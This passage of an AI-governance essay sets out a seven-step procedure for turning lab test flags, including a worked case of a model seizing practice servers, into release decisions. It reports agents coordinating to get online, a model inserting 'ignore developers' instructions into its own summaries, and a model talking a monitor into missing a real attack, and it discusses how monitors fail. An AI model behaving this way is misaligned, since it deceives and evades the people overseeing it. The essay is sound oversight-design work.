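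There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works in practice. A written plan is not enough. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incident response, on May 28, two days after its agents first used their message board to help them get online. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found "some good prosaic stuff in the action plan" but little deep reflection.

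These rules also don't cover results like the three server runs at the invented lab. The model did what the test asked and never left the practice network, so a monitor for escapes would have had nothing to block, but the result should still have changed the release.

### Seven steps from test to decision

The procedure below combines the labs' new rules with methods from hospitals, industry and accident inquiries.

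| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what each gate's result would change | Industrial alarm standards; using it for AI tests is an inference |
| 2. Keep the top tier for decisive findings | Inference from research on hospital alerts |
| 3. Give each decisive finding an owner, a deadline and a default of pausing | OpenAI's rule for severe alerts; using it for release decisions is an inference |
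| 4. Open the decision memo with the strongest evidence against going ahead | Inference from system cards and experiments on irrelevant facts |
| 5. Require written reasons for dismissing a flag | Anthropic is tightening its criteria; the written reasons are an inference |
| 6. Give testers and dissenters a direct route to the board | Inference that goes beyond OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels |
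| 7. Plant test warnings | OpenAI tests its monitors this way; testing the people is an inference |

#### Before the tests begin

For every gate, staff write down in one sentence which result would change which decision. For example, they might write, "If the model takes over a practice server without help, it goes only to vetted users until we have tested a safeguard." They do this before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the model.

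If nobody can complete the sentence, the lab should remove the gate or, if the test helps researchers compare models over time, move it to an appendix. The rule does not exclude strange results, because "Someone must find out what this means before the release" counts as a change. Staff should also check that the test works. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a model could in principle complete each task. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

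#### When a flag comes in

The top tier is only for decisive findings, including a failure to rule out a serious danger. The tier should have no fixed size, because a quota would exclude some decisive findings in a month with many of them. If a large number of findings qualify, either the standard is badly written or the model is not ready.

Ranking can be selective enough for a small team to read every alert. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a monitoring system at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of AI agents' coding sessions over about five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from deliberate red-teaming. The system raised no alerts at the highest level, so nobody has seen that tier work.

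Each decisive finding needs one named owner, who should not be responsible for the launch. The affected step pauses unless someone shows by the deadline that the finding is false or that safeguards deal with it, so the owner does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The pause should cover as little as possible, such as public access to one model, so that people are willing to pause.

A pause makes sense at a much lower probability of danger than a cancellation does. In the earlier 40-gate example, cancelling was worthwhile above a 3.2 percent chance of danger. Suppose a short delay loses one unit and always reveals whether the model is dangerous. Since releasing a dangerous model loses 300 units, the lab should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 0.33 percent (1/300). Real investigations are less reliable, which raises this threshold, but a finding far too weak to justify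 cancelling a release can still justify a week's delay.

Dangers can also become apparent after release. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed that labs make contingency plans in case their earlier checks fall short. The same owner and default could apply to these later findings, except that the lab would restrict access instead of delaying release.

A reviewer who dismisses a flag at any level should write down the harmless explanation, the evidence for it and what would disprove it. The explanation "It came from a hacking test" would fail this standard on June 27 because it does not address whether the agents were allowed to communicate. A colleague should check a random sample of dismissals. Each dismissal should apply only to the model that was tested, so that reviewers take a fresh look if the same weakness appears in the next one.

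#### The memo and the route to the board

The people who approve a release should receive a short memo that opens with the strongest evidence against releasing the model, in the tester's words. The memo should then describe what has changed since the last model and since a fixed model from about a year earlier, because the longer comparison can reveal gradual increases.

Testers also need a way to bypass a manager who shortens their findings. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to escalate issues promptly and promises to protect people who speak up in good faith. It dates from January, before a team saw the message board in May. Such a policy helps only if someone recognises that they have a concern to raise.

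Staff who raise concerns can also face retaliation, even when they use internal channels. AIWI, which advises AI staff on raising concerns, cites research by Kohn and others finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, since most people may report internally first.

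A lab can avoid much of this problem by escalating decisive findings automatically. The tester's original note would go to the board's safety committee and the finding's owner at the same time, so nobody would have to accuse a manager of anything to get it to the committee. Anyone who disagrees with how a lower-ranked finding was handled could send the committee a page of their own.

#### Planting test warnings

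A lab can test whether warnings get through by inserting realistic false ones and tracking them. Someone outside the reporting chain would write a convincing false test result, place it among the real ones, and record who saw it, when, and what they did. The lab can then estimate *q*, the chance that a decisive result changes the decision, from the share of false warnings that reach the right person and prompt the right response. It can use the timestamps to find where the others stopped.

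OpenAI already tests its software in similar ways. It replayed a small set of past cases of model misbehavior with a new monitoring system running. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It is also adding tripwires and automatic probes that check whether its security controls work. These methods show whether an alert goes off, but they don't test whether anyone acts on it. The company's draft framework of December 2023 already provided for safety drills, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

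Planting only a few warnings gives a rough estimate of *q*. If 14 out of 20 get through, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true value could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. Even if all 20 get through, the lab could still be losing 14 percent of its warnings.

A lab could directly test whether longer reports make critical warnings easier to miss by randomly assigning the same kinds of warning to long and short reports and comparing the share that get through (*q*). It would need about 60 warnings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in *q* from 90 to 70 percent. Monitoring alerts and flags on training environments are common enough for this. No lab releases enough models to run the test on release reviews alone, but several labs could pool their results.

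Planted warnings are also false alarms, so too many could teach staff to ignore real ones. The lab should keep them rare, tell staff that they exist and require people to treat every warning as real until told otherwise. The lab should reveal each planted warning before it delays a release. Some should be as ambiguous as three odd runs out of 200, because a test that used only obvious disasters would overestimate *q*.

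### One release, worked through

If the invented lab had followed this procedure, its staff would have gone through their 40 gates before testing, found that 14 would change nothing, and assigned those results to an appendix. They would have written a sentence for each of the other 26. For the server test, they would have written that a success rate of 20 percent requires new safeguards and that someone must read the transcript of any complete takeover.

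The gates produce four flags:

- The model takes over a practice server in three of 200 runs. The score is below 20 percent, but the second part of the rule applies. This is the only decisive finding.
- After an hour of goading, the model writes that it hates its makers. Staff place this in the lower tier because the model behaves well in ordinary use.
- A biology score rises from 41 to 43. The level for action is 60, so this also goes in the lower tier.
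- Software reports that the model contacted an unknown server. A reviewer matches the address to an approved source of software, attaches the log and dismisses the flag.

The lab now has four deadlines before the planned release and one after it.

| Time | What the lab knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days before | Three takeovers in 200 runs | A security lead becomes the owner; the tester's two pages go to the board committee |
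| 8 days before | A rebuilt environment produces four more takeovers in 200 runs, so a fault is unlikely | Nobody has shown the finding to be false, so public release pauses |
| 5 days before | With a new filter, no takeovers in 200 runs | The pause continues and the owner orders 3,000 runs |
| 2 days before | With the filter, no takeovers in the first 2,000 runs | The chief executive approves access for 30 vetted organisations only |
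| 6 days after | With the filter, no takeovers in 3,000 runs | Public release, with accounts suspended after five blocked attacks |

The third decision may look overcautious, but zero successes in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent, which is what the tester found without any filter. The first page of the memo two days before the planned release reads as follows:

> The decision is whether to release the model to the public on Friday. If nobody decides by 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the public release stays paused. The strongest evidence against release is that the model, without help, took over a well-defended practice server in 7 of 400 runs. If real networks are equally hard to break into, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With the new filter on, the model failed in all 2,000 runs, but the true success rate could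 still be 0.15 percent, which would give the same attacker a 26 percent chance. We have not tested people who try to trick the filter. The previous model never took over a server in 200 runs. The biology score rose from 41 to 43, and was 30 a year ago. We act at 60. The launch lead thinks real networks are harder to attack than ours, but the tester disagrees and recommends waiting. We could release to everyone, release to 30 vetted organisations, or wait, and the owner recommends the vetted release. Page 2 covers the other flags, two in the lower tier and one dismissed.

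The public release is six days late and still carries some risk. After 3,000 clean runs, the true success rate could be as high as 0.1 percent, so someone who gets five attempts has at most about a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding. Someone with 40 accounts gets 200 attempts and has up to an 18 percent chance. The executives may reasonably accept that risk or ask for stricter account checks.

### Where the procedure could fail

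Any ranking favours dangers that people already know about. OpenAI's planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised communication between agents and attacks on other companies' controls, which closely match the July incident. The next incident may look different. One case OpenAI disclosed in September involved an unreleased model that had put instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, and few people would have written a trigger for them in advance.

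Reading a random sample of low-ranked flags gives reviewers some chance of noticing unfamiliar problems. If they read 20 of 200 flags, they have a 10 percent chance of seeing any particular flag, but a 66 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten that share a cause. They still have to recognise the problem, and the sample can't include a danger that no test picked up.

A default of pausing also gives staff a reason to rank findings lower. An engineer who expects a top-tier label to delay a colleague's launch may decide that "moderate" is fair. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives teams a similar reason to declare an alert false quickly, since doing so avoids a pause. Anyone should therefore be able to raise a finding's rank, but only a reviewer with no stake in the launch should be able to lower it. A board committee could also check how many findings staff downgraded shortly before a deadline.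 Planted warnings would also help, since the lab knows what rank they deserve.

AI is probably necessary for sorting millions of records, but it can be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that the internet was a simulation and so missed a real attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

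One remedy is to add a second monitor that sees a model's actions but not its stated reasons for them. Anthropic found some support for this idea when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system. But an action can look harmless without its context, so a lab should keep both monitors and send disagreements to a person. The lab could also let AI raise a top-tier flag but not close one.

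No procedure can stop leaders who understand a warning from going ahead anyway. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can reject the safety group's recommendations. Leaders can also change the rules, as Anthropic's did when they weakened the company's commitment to pause. A lab could make this harder by applying any change only to models it has not yet begun to test, but the same leaders could drop that rule too.

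The procedure would still make such a decision harder to disguise. The memo and the board's copy of the tester's note would show what the executives knew and when, so they could not later claim to have missed the warning in a long report. That record is useful only to someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator or a board willing to overrule the chief executive.
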